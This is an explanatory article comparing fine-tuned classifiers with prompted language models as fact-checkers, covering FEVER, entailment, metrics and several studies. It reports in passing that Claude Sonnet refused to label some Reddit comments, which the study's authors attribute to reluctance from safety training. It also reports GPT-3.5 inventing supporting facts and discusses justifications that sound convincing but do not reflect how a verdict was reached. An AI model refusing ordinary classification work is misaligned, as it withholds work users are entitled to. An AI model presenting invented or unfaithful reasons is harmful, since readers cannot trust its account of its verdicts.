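# Language models and fine-tuned classifiers as judges of factual claims, and the effect of false but plausible justifications on trust

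## How do a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted language model judge a claim?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to assess whether factual claims are true, or whether the available evidence supports them. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, which can take from several hours to several days per claim, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). The two main kinds of software used are fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models. A fine-tuned classifier is a pre-trained language model, usually a small one such as Google's BERT, that developers train further on claims with known answers. It outputs only a label. A prompted language model is a large generative model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that is given the task in words, without being trained on it, and writes an answer. The label that either one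 gives a claim is called a verdict, and the text that a language model gives as its reasons is called a justification.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia and then checked against Wikipedia. The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The paper discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian". If the evidence is the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", the verdict under the FEVER guidelines is "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators may not use their own knowledge to fill the gap. Most people would answer "refuted", which would be the correct verdict if the evidence also included a sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship. Other datasets use between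 two and 27 labels, including the in-between grades of fact-checking organisations, such as "mostly true".

### Three tasks that share a name

The claim about Shakira is false as a statement about the world, but the task in FEVER is only to judge what the evidence shows. Evidence can also support a claim that is no longer correct. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, includes the claim "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner" and counts an August 2005 news report that calls him a seven-time winner as enough to establish it. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency disqualified him from all seven wins. A system that labels the claim "supported" because of the 2005 report has done the evidence task correctly, but the label would mislead anyone who took it as a statement about the record today. Guo and colleagues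 prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself.

Classifying whole news items as fake or real is a different task from verifying claims. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) group the two under one heading in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey of 199 papers, but note the difference. Claim verification deals with short, explicit claims and usually compares them with evidence, whereas fake news detection deals with longer texts and draws on context, language and style.

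*Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known comparisons, found that fine-tuned BERT beat GPT-3.5 at detecting fake news. Both models received only the text of Chinese and English news items, with no evidence. The paper also sorted the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for 500 items in each language. Factual accuracy came up in only 17% of the Chinese items and 24% of the English ones, while remarks on the wording came up in 65% and 71%. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled a warning that nearly all of this year's cherries had maggots as fake, citing its urgent, panicky tone. Judging by tone is a sensible way to spot a dubious post, but it doesn't check whether the claim is true.

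### What the judge has to go on

Even within one task, error rates depend on the evidence setting, meaning what the judge receives along with the claim.

A model may receive only the claim. A small classifier then has only the claim's wording and whatever it retained from pre-training, and Guo and colleagues warn that relying on surface patterns misses well-presented misinformation. A large language model has much more to draw on, and its training text may well have contained the answer, so testing it on the claim alone is partly a test of memory. Guo and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that judging without evidence makes justification impossible, but generative models now produce reasons with or without evidence in the prompt.

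In another setting, people have picked out the relevant passage, and the judge only has to read it correctly. This is convenient for researchers, but Guo and colleagues call it unrealistic because a newsroom checking a rumour has to find the decisive passage itself.

The remaining setting requires the system to search. Searching is hard partly because a claim often lacks the words that would lead to its refutation. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which can be refuted by a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island and never mentions Fiji. Their 2018 system searched Wikipedia and reached the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When they gave credit only if the system had also found the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.87%. They then replaced parts of the system with the annotators' choices and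 found that selecting the sentences was the hardest part.

A score from the search setting therefore mixes errors of search with errors of judgement, so it makes little sense to compare it with a score from a test with hand-picked evidence. Much of the literature leaves out the search. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for finding evidence.

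### Entailment, and the pipeline around it

Once they have evidence, most verifiers treat the judgement as a problem of textual entailment, also known as natural language inference. The standard definition, which NIST repeats, is that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction only, so "she won in Paris" entails "she won", but not the reverse. The reader may use background knowledge to get from the text to the hypothesis, but may not rely on that knowledge alone. A language model breaks this rule if it labels the Shakira claim "refuted" because her biography was in its training data, even if it recalls the biography accurately.

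*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) made the approach practical for neural networks by providing 570,152 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A description of a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping". A description of two men smiling is neutral towards the statement that they are laughing at cats on the floor, because the statement could be true or false. In fact-checking, the three labels become "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", with almost no change in meaning.

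Some pairs have no clear answer. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by having people write each sentence about a specific scene, which real claims lack. Even so, when five people labelled a pair, all five agreed only 58% of the time.

In a working product, entailment is one step among several. Setty (2024), in *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models*, describes the pipeline at Factiverse, a Norwegian company:

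1. Claim detection. The software splits an article into sentences, and a fine-tuned classifier picks out those worth checking, leaving aside opinions and questions.
2. Evidence search. A large language model turns each claim into several questions, which go to Google, Bing, Wikipedia and other engines, as well as to a store of 280,000 earlier fact-checks. The system removes duplicates and keeps the three paragraphs most similar to the claim.
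3. Verdict. After the system has excluded websites known for misinformation, a second fine-tuned classifier decides for each snippet whether it supports or refutes the claim, and the majority wins.

Setty concedes that researchers have not agreed on how to combine snippets or weigh their sources. With a simple majority vote, two inaccurate web pages outweigh one accurate page, so the verdict is wrong even if the classifier interprets all three correctly.

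### Inside the classifier

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning, and most fine-tuned classifiers are still trained this way. In pre-training, they selected 15% of the word pieces in books and English Wikipedia at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This produced a general-purpose language model, which needs fine-tuning before it can give a verdict on a claim.

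The claim and the evidence go in together, as one sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. Inside the network every word piece can draw on every other, so the model's representation of "Canadian" in the claim comes to depend on "Colombian" in the evidence. At the final layer the front marker has its own vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, which stands for the pair as a whole. Call it h. The developer adds one new layer, a matrix W with a row for each verdict, that converts h into one score per verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the step as

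p(y | x) = softmax(W h + b)

where x is the input, y a verdict and b a constant for each verdict. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the Shakira pair scores of 0.5 for "supported", 2.0 for "refuted" and 1.0 for "not enough information" (the numbers are invented). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23, so the classifier's verdict is "refuted", but the FEVER label is "not enough information". Training measures this error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Here the loss is −ln 0.23, or about 1.5. If that probability had been 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch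 of labelled pairs. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times in their main set of language tests.

With three verdicts, W has only 2,304 entries. The other 110 million or so parameters come from pre-training, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them too. Fine-tuning still takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues say that every result in their paper can be reproduced within an hour on a single Google cloud processor, starting from the pre-trained model.

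Fine-tuning familiarizes a classifier with a particular set of labels. After enough examples, it can learn FEVER's convention of labeling a claim "not enough information" when the evidence mentions a different nationality from the one claimed. A language model that has not seen the dataset cannot know this convention unless the prompt explains it. Part of any advantage for fine-tuning may come from learning the labeling conventions rather than from a better grasp of the facts.

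### Inside the prompted language model

A generative model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, given all the text so far. To get a verdict, the user writes an instruction, adds the claim and any evidence, and asks for one of the permitted labels. Because the model has no layer for verdicts, a program or a person then has to find the verdict in the reply.

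That last step can fail in ways that a classifier can't. Setty found that Mistral-7b, a small open model, had trouble following the instruction to classify. Hu and colleagues sometimes assigned GPT-3.5 a role in the prompt, partly to make it refuse less often. Answers can also vary between runs, because language models usually pick tokens partly at random. Setty kept the randomness low, repeated every experiment three times and reported the average.

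Prompts differ mainly in whether they contain worked examples and whether they ask for reasoning before the verdict. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations. Their zero-shot prompt contained only the task description and the news item. Their few-shot prompt added four labelled items, two real and two fake. To get reasoning without examples, they added a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". To get reasoning with examples, they also included written reasons taken from the model's own earlier answers, using only those that were correct and sensible.

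The reasons a language model writes can influence its verdict only if they come first, since reasons written afterwards did not exist when the model gave the verdict. When the reasons do come first, the verdict is conditional on them, but they may or may not have shaped it.

Some systems combine features of both designs. Specialised verifiers such as MiniCheck are medium-sized models trained to check a claim against a document. They learn from labelled examples, like a classifier, but produce an answer the way a language model does.

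### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. It works well when the verdicts are equally common, as in FEVER's test set, which has 3,333 claims of each kind, but badly otherwise. For example, if 80 of 100 claims are false, a model that labels every claim false is 80% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

The F1 score shows this. For each verdict, precision is how often the model is correct when it gives that verdict, and recall is how often it gives that verdict when it should. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "false", precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.89. The model identifies none of the 20 true claims, so F1 for "true" is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, here about 0.44, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

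Test sets used in practice are this unbalanced. Hu and colleagues' English test set has 1,024 real items and 234 fake ones, so answering "real" every time would give 81% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.45. Hu and colleagues report macro-F1, as does Setty, who gives unbalanced classes as the reason. The two measures can rank the same pair of models differently, and comparing one model's accuracy with another's macro-F1 doesn't show which model is better.

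### Right verdicts, true reasons, faithful reasons

Both measures cover only the verdict. That is nearly everything a classifier produces, since its only other output is a probability. A language model also gives reasons, which are much of its appeal because, as Guo and colleagues note, merely calling something false often fails to persuade. In a new line of work that includes *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), models write the entire fact-checking article.

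A model's justification can be wrong whether or not its verdict is right. Suppose a model answers "not enough information" about Shakira, on the grounds that the evidence doesn't mention her nationality. The verdict is right, but the reason is false because the evidence calls her Colombian. If the model instead answers "refuted" because she is Colombian, the reason is true, but the verdict doesn't follow from it under FEVER's rules. Both are hallucinated justifications, a term that covers false or unsupported statements and invalid inferences.

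A justification is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the verdict. The bad inference from "Colombian" to "not Canadian" is faithful if that is how the model arrived at "refuted". A model might also give the correct verdict, "not enough information", and explain that people can hold two citizenships, when it actually chose that verdict because it tends to do so for any short claim about nationality. That justification would be true but unfaithful, and readers could not use it to predict how the model will judge the next claim. Guo and colleagues hold that a good justification reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct.

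Factiverse's pipeline is designed to produce the verdict and its justification separately. A classifier and a vote determine the verdict, and then a large language model summarises the snippets as the justification. The summary may describe the evidence accurately, but it cannot explain why the classifier labelled a snippet as it did, because the language model was not involved in that decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that nothing guarantees the faithfulness of such after-the-fact explanations, where a separate component has learned from human-written examples.

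These explanations do tend to be plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

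## Where have fine-tuned classifiers made fewer errors?

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested small fine-tuned classifiers and much larger language models on the same items, and found that the classifiers made fewer errors. Some of the language models, such as GPT-3.5, are now outdated. But a June 2026 study got the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the use of old models can't fully explain the finding.

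### News items judged on their text alone

Hu and colleagues published their comparison of BERT with GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT, in early 2024. They used two collections of news items labelled real or fake: Weibo21, from the Chinese social network Weibo, and GossipCop, which consists of English-language entertainment news. BERT trained on 5,204 Chinese and 3,884 English items, and both models then judged 1,951 Chinese and 1,258 English ones. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and split the data by date, because BERT could otherwise have met the same stories in training and in the test. Neither model received any evidence. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

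| Method | Weibo21 (Chinese) | GossipCop (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with reasoning | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot with reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |

Giving GPT-3.5 four labelled examples raised its score in both languages. Asking it to reason step by step raised the English score by almost 0.1 when the prompt had no examples, but lowered the Chinese score from 0.725 to 0.681 when it had them. Comparing BERT with the best of the four prompts slightly favours GPT-3.5, because nobody could have known before the test which prompt would score highest.

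In Chinese, BERT got 75.4% of the items right and GPT-3.5 got 73.4%, a small difference of about 39 items. In English, BERT got 86.2% right, while GPT-3.5 with its best prompt got 81.3%, which is no better than calling every item real. BERT wasn't good at finding fake celebrity news either, with an F1 score of 0.615 for the fake items, compared with 0.519 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 often gave sensible-looking reasons, so Hu and colleagues checked which kinds of reason went with correct verdicts. In their sample of 500 items per language, GPT-3.5 scored 0.698 in Chinese and 0.680 in English when its reasons relied on common sense, for example when it called a story about an official with nine properties and six wives too outrageous to be true. When its reasons relied on recalled facts, it scored 0.629 and 0.626, below its 0.677 and 0.666 on the full test sets with the same kind of prompt. One item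 reported that China's 18th National Congress had approved marriage from the age of 18. GPT-3.5 labelled it real on the grounds that Chinese law allowed people to marry at 18, but the minimum ages are 22 for men and 20 for women.

Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was hallucinating in such cases. The marriage example fits that explanation, but the pattern is based on few items. Arguments from fact came up in about 85 of the Chinese items and 120 of the English ones, and these items may have been harder to begin with.

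Hu and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to consider only one aspect at a time, across the full test sets. When it considered only common sense, it scored 0.698 in English, better than the 0.666 it scored when free to reason in any way. They concluded that GPT-3.5 could produce useful reasons but was bad at choosing among them and weighing them.

Hu and colleagues then combined three judges: BERT, GPT-3.5 considering only common sense, and GPT-3.5 considering only the wording. A majority vote scored 0.735 in Chinese and 0.724 in English, worse than BERT alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it. They also calculated an "oracle" score, which counts an item as correct if at least one judge got it right. The oracle scores were 0.908 in Chinese and 0.878 in English, which encouraged them to build ARG, where BERT uses GPT-3.5's reasons. However, the oracle score is weaker evidence than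 it seems, because if three people each answered a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin, at least one would be right 87.5% of the time.

A later test on the same two collections gave less uniform results. *MRAFnd* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 0.783 on the Chinese collection, Weibo21, and 0.650 on GossipCop. The Weibo21 score is above BERT's 0.753, but it comes from a benchmark for news with images, and the selection of items may differ. On GossipCop, GPT-4o still scored well below BERT. Perhaps it is hard to tell from the text of a celebrity story whether it is true without having seen thousands of similar labelled stories.

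*MANTIS* (2026) describes a test of whether changing the tone of news items hurts fine-tuned classifiers more than prompted language models. The test used items from GossipCop and political news from PolitiFact. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrote them to change their style, their emotional intensity or how hard they pushed readers to engage, while keeping the claims the same. Two people checked a sample of 60 rewrites, some of them in Chinese, and agreed that 58 had kept the claims intact. The classifiers did worse on at least one kind of rewriting, but the prompted models, which included Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, saw their performance fall further. Both kinds of model evidently rely on tone, so that reliance can't by itself explain why classifiers such as BERT make fewer errors.

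### Claims in many languages

The news items in these tests came without evidence. Setty, also in 2024, gave models evidence that Factiverse's software had found on the web. He compared a classifier, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT), with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7b. Averaged over 46 languages, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.575, against 0.509 for Mistral-7b, 0.460 for GPT-4 and 0.440 for GPT-3.5. It was also better at picking out sentences worth checking, scoring 0.743 against 0.624 for GPT-4.

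Language models wrote better search-engine questions than T5, a smaller model fine-tuned for the purpose. Setty kept the fine-tuned classifier as the judge of English claims and changed only the model that wrote the questions. The classifier scored 0.632 with questions from T5, 0.719 with questions from GPT-4, and 0.741 with questions from GPT-3.5. Setty suspects that GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 because its longer questions led the search off topic. The gain from T5 to GPT-3.5, about 0.11, is larger than most of the gaps between judges in Hu and colleagues' table.

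Setty calls his results preliminary, and the test set is tiny. Only 38 of its 100 sentences are claims to verify, 26 of them true and 12 false. The classifier led in 37 languages, but the versions in other languages are machine translations of the same claims, so this is much weaker evidence than 37 separate tests would be. In English, the classifier's lead over GPT-4 is about eight claims at most.

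Labelling all 38 claims true would have been right 68% of the time. Averaged over languages, the classifier was right 59% of the time and GPT-4 only 43%, which is worse than flipping a coin. When a capable model does that badly on a two-way choice, the prompt or the evidence is probably part of the problem. Setty also works for Factiverse, whose product relies on such classifiers, and the test claims and some of the training data came from the company. These concerns don't make the result wrong, but on its own it is weak evidence of how good GPT-4 was at judging claims.

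*When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, July 2025) reports a much larger multilingual test. The test used X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites. Each claim comes with up to five short pieces of evidence and has one of seven labels: true, mostly true, partly true or misleading, mostly false, false, complicated, or other. A small version of XLM-RoBERTa, with 270 million parameters, scored 57.7% macro-F1 after training on 19,079 claims, while the best language model scored 16.9%.

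The language models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Unlike the other groups, Shcharbakova and colleagues also used the training data for the language models. They put seven examples in some prompts, one for each label, and fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 16.9% came from a fine-tuned Qwen that was given only the claims. With evidence, the score dropped to 15.9%. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that the language models had trouble using the evidence, but they note that the difference is small and that X-Fact's snippets may not contain enough information to decide the claim.

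A gap of 40 points is too large to accept without checking. If the test set has roughly the same mix of labels as the training set, choosing among the seven labels at random would score about 12%, so the language models had learned almost nothing from 19,079 examples. The fine-tuned Qwen with evidence labelled 39.5% of the claims correctly, but it could have done that by answering "false" nearly every time, since 39.4% of the training claims are labelled "false".

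Shcharbakova and colleagues point out that XLM-RoBERTa scored 51.4% even when they trained only its output layer, so more thorough fine-tuning can't be the only reason for the gap. But that layer was made for the seven labels, whereas a program had to extract the language models' labels from their replies. Shcharbakova and colleagues left checking that step for errors to future work, and they ran the language models in a compressed 4-bit form. Similar training worked well in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), where Mistral-7B scored 88.4% after training on only 1,008 claims with three possible labels. A fine-tuned biomedical relative of BERT scored 87.5%, and GPT-5 without such training scored 77.9%. The X-Fact study is good evidence that a small classifier can handle seven labels and many languages, but weak evidence about what language models can do.

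### With the fact-checker's article and without it

A classifier's advantage may depend on the text the models are given. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested models on three tasks, using English claims that organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and AFP had already rated. They reduced the ratings to true and false, counting mixed and unproven claims as false. The classifier was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pre-training. The language models were Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3, which anyone can download.

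In one task, the models only had to decide whether a fact-checking article was about a given claim. The language models did better than RoBERTa with most prompts, and the larger Llama 3 model reached an F1 of about 0.9. RoBERTa was at a disadvantage because it can process only 512 tokens, and the articles could be longer than 20,000 characters.

In another task, the models judged a claim after reading the fact-checker's article, which states the answer. On false claims, RoBERTa reached an F1 of about 0.95 and the larger Llama 3 about 0.9. All the models did worse on true claims, and RoBERTa's lead was bigger. Part of the problem was that Fontana and colleagues asked the language models for a score from 0 to 100 in a fixed layout. With a typical prompt, the smaller Llama 3 failed to provide a usable score 39% of the time, and the larger one about 7% of the time. These failures matter in practice,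 but they are not errors of judgement, and a better output format could remove many of them.

The remaining task was closest to real fact-checking. The language models received a claim, its date and usually its author, and could run one search on Google or Wikipedia. Fontana and colleagues restricted the Google results by date so that the search would not return the fact-check itself. RoBERTa did better than all three language models, even though it had no search and judged only the text of the claim.

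RoBERTa had nothing to check the claims against in this task, so it must have learned which topics, people and phrases tend to appear in claims these organisations rate "false", perhaps with some help from facts it picked up in pre-training. This could help an editor decide what to look at first, but the model would fail on a false claim that resembles the true ones. It is also unclear how much search helped the language models. Fontana and colleagues report better scores with search in their results, particularly when the model received a summary of the pages, but write in their conclusion that outside information did not improve performance.

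The high proportion of false claims in the sample makes the scores look better than they are. For each year from 2013 to 2023 the sample has 25 true and 25 false claims, but for 2024 it has 30 true and 470 false ones. A program that called everything false would get an F1 of about 0.83 for false claims on the whole sample, and 0.97 on the claims from 2024, so an F1 of 0.9 is a modest achievement. The models did better on false claims from 2024 than on older ones, a pattern that the mix of claims would produce by itself. Fontana and colleagues suggest that changes in language or in the claims themselves may have played a part.

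### Replies to misinformation

The most recent classifier win came from sorting comments about claims rather than judging whether the claims were true. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, collected 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated: that one couple owns almost all the water in California ("False"), that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19 ("Mostly False"), and that the tattoos of Kilmar Ábrego García prove he belongs to a gang ("Pants on Fire", the lowest grade). The task was to sort the comments into those that spread the claim ("belief"), those that correct it ("fact-check") and the rest ("other"), with 100 comments of each kind per claim.

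RoBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.62 after training on 240 comments per claim. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, scored 0.59. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, the highest of the seven models that had no training on the task. Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 scored 0.48, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model than Haiku, scored 0.42. RoBERTa's lead over Haiku is statistically significant overall and for the claims about water and bleach, but not for the one about tattoos. RoBERTa was also much faster and cheaper to run. It took 0.007 seconds per comment on the researchers' own hardware, while Haiku took about 10 seconds, including the time to reach Anthropic's servers, and cost about $1.32 per 1,000 comments.

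Most of the difference came from the "belief" comments, where RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.52, Haiku 0.34 and Sonnet 0.17. Lee and colleagues blame Sonnet's safety training, which they think makes it reluctant to accuse anyone of spreading misinformation. Sonnet did refuse to answer for five of the 900 comments.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt contained the comment and the three labels, but not the claim that the comment was about. Without information that the thread is about a false claim, a model has little basis for labelling an angry remark about billionaires "spreads misinformation". The labelling rules were also unusual. For the bleach claim, "belief" included ridicule and political humour, so a joke at Trump's expense could count as spreading misinformation. RoBERTa could learn this from its training comments, but the language models' prompt didn't include it.

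When Lee and colleagues replaced the three general labels with six specific ones for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse", Sonnet's scores rose to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 for the three claims, compared with RoBERTa's 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56. This cut Sonnet's average deficit from 0.20 to about 0.05. The specific labels gave the language models some help, because Lee and colleagues wrote them after looking through the labelled comments. They did not test prompts with worked examples, the obvious way to convey the labelling rules.

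Someone who asks Claude whether one couple owns California's water can get a correct answer even if the model can't tell sarcasm from sincerity on Reddit. Lee and colleagues therefore overreach when they argue that their results bear on people who ask a chatbot whether a claim is true.

### What the winning classifiers had in common

| Study | What the models judged | Classifier's training data | Classifier | Best language model |
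|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Real or fake news, text only | 5,204 Chinese and 3,884 English items | 0.753 and 0.765 | 0.725 and 0.702 |
| Setty | True or false claims, with search results | FEVER and Factiverse's fact-checks | 0.575 | 0.509 |
| Shcharbakova and colleagues | Claims with seven labels, with or without evidence | 19,079 claims | 0.577 | 0.169 |
| Fontana and colleagues | True or false claims, with the fact-check | Claims from the same fact-checkers | about 0.95 (false claims only) | about 0.9 (false claims only) |
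| Lee and colleagues | Replies to three false claims | 240 comments per claim | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The scores are macro-F1 except in the row for Fontana and colleagues, and they are comparable only within a row.

In all five studies, at least some of the classifier's training labels came from the same source as the test. Lee and colleagues even trained RoBERTa on comments about the same claims that were in the test. X-Fact suggests how much this helps, because it includes claims in familiar languages from fact-checking sites that don't appear in the training data. On those claims, XLM-RoBERTa's score fell from 57.7% to 47.6%, and the score of mT5, another small multilingual model, fell from 47.6% to 22.2%. A classifier may therefore lose much of its lead when the claims come from a new source, and an organisation without thousands of labelled claims of its own should expect the lower score.

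The labels also followed conventions fixed in advance, which were as arbitrary as FEVER's rule about nationality. These conventions covered questions such as whether an unproven claim counts as false and where "mostly false" ends and "partly true" begins. Sonnet's scores jumped after the labels changed, which suggests that knowing the conventions can matter a great deal.

Uneven classes also help a classifier, because it learns from training how common each label is. For instance, about a quarter of the GossipCop training items are fake, and a language model given one item at a time has no access to that proportion. But a classifier can make fewer errors than a language model without this advantage, as RoBERTa did on the Reddit comments, where all the classes were the same size.

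Two of the studies include many languages for which there is little text to learn from. XLM-RoBERTa was pre-trained on 100 languages, whereas Llama 3.1 officially supports eight. On X-Fact, XLM-RoBERTa scored 43.2% in 12 languages absent from the labelled training claims. In Setty's test of picking out sentences worth checking, however, the language models did better in some languages that XLM-RoBERTa does not support. Small classifiers therefore have an advantage in less common languages only if they were pre-trained on those languages.

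## Where do language models match or beat fine-tuned classifiers?

Compared with smaller trained models, prompted language models have done best on text unlike the smaller models' training data and on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. The evidence begins in 2023, before most of the results in favour of classifiers, and includes tests of models released in 2026. Many of these studies compare language models with a specialised verifier such as MiniCheck, whose largest version has 7 billion parameters, rather than a small classifier such as BERT.

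### Two studies from 2023

In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) first measured how often four language models make things up. Each model wrote five-sentence paragraphs about Wikipedia topics, and paid workers checked every sentence against Wikipedia. Text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, did best, with 5 fully factual paragraphs out of 22. An 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5 did worst, with none out of 25.

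Guan and colleagues then had FLAN-T5 and two OpenAI models judge claims, using ten passages from a search of Wikipedia and no worked examples. The opponent was FiD, a fine-tuned model with 780 million parameters, which they trained separately for each of three collections of claims. The models got these shares of the claims right:

| Model | FEVER | BoolQ-FV | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, fine-tuned | 94.6% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
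| FLAN-T5, prompted | 93.8% | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 92.8% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 91.7% | 81.7% | 77.5% |

FiD beat FLAN-T5 only on FEVER, by eight claims in 1,000, even though it had been trained on claims from each dataset it was tested on. FLAN-T5 did better on BoolQ-FV, where the claims come from search-engine questions, and on FM2, where they come from a game whose players try to fool each other. However, Google had already tuned FLAN-T5 on more than 1,800 tasks, including textual entailment, so its success is partly due to that training.

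Guan and colleagues also compared FiD, a fine-tuned version of the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, with the same model without the extra training. FiD's scores correlated more strongly with the human labels on FEVER (0.91, against 0.86 without the training). The correlation was weaker on sentences that language models had completed from the first two words of FEVER claims (0.64 against 0.75) and on sentences from the Wikipedia paragraphs (0.47 against 0.56). FiD also processes its evidence somewhat differently, so the training may not explain the whole change, but the results are what one would expect from a model that has learned patterns specific to one dataset.

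Only 27% of the sentences in those paragraphs were factual. Of the sentences that FiD accepted, 36% were factual, compared with 76% for the large FLAN-T5. The OpenAI models were also too lenient, since only 52% of the sentences ChatGPT accepted and 39% of those text-davinci-003 accepted were factual. Models could therefore judge unfamiliar text poorly even without fine-tuning.

Good evidence mattered more than the choice of model. ChatGPT got 82.0% of the FEVER claims right with no evidence, 94.4% with the passage annotators had picked, and 61.5% with ten random passages. When Guan and colleagues supplied a single made-up sentence that contradicted the correct label, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 24.0% and FLAN-T5's to 9.4%. They think ChatGPT's accuracy fell less because it relies more on its own knowledge. Relying on that knowledge helps if the evidence comes from an unreliable website, but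 under textual entailment rules, FLAN-T5 was right to follow the sentence it received.

*Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results for GPT-3.5. It used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence selected by people. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, labelled 65.6% of the claims correctly. GPT-3.5 did worse than DeBERTa with a plain zero-shot prompt, at 56.6%. The paper also tried two longer prompts, one that defined the task and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and with the better of these GPT-3.5 beat DeBERTa, at 72.4%.

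GPT-3.5 did far worse on CHEF, a Chinese collection. It got at most 35.1% right, about the same as guessing among three labels, while the best earlier system got 79.9%. Part of the problem was the language of the instructions. With three worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 35.1% when prompted in Chinese and 21.9% in English.

Cao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 supply evidence from memory for the AVeriTeC claims, and its accuracy fell to 51.8%. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The letter came from a satirical article published in 2011, but GPT-3.5 described it in detail, including a date in October 1998, and judged the claim wrongly.

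### Correcting the answer key

A model that gives the right verdict is marked wrong if the dataset's label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how much such errors affect comparisons between models. They compared 12 language models with MiniCheck 7B on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. They had already used a language model to discard statements that nobody could check as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

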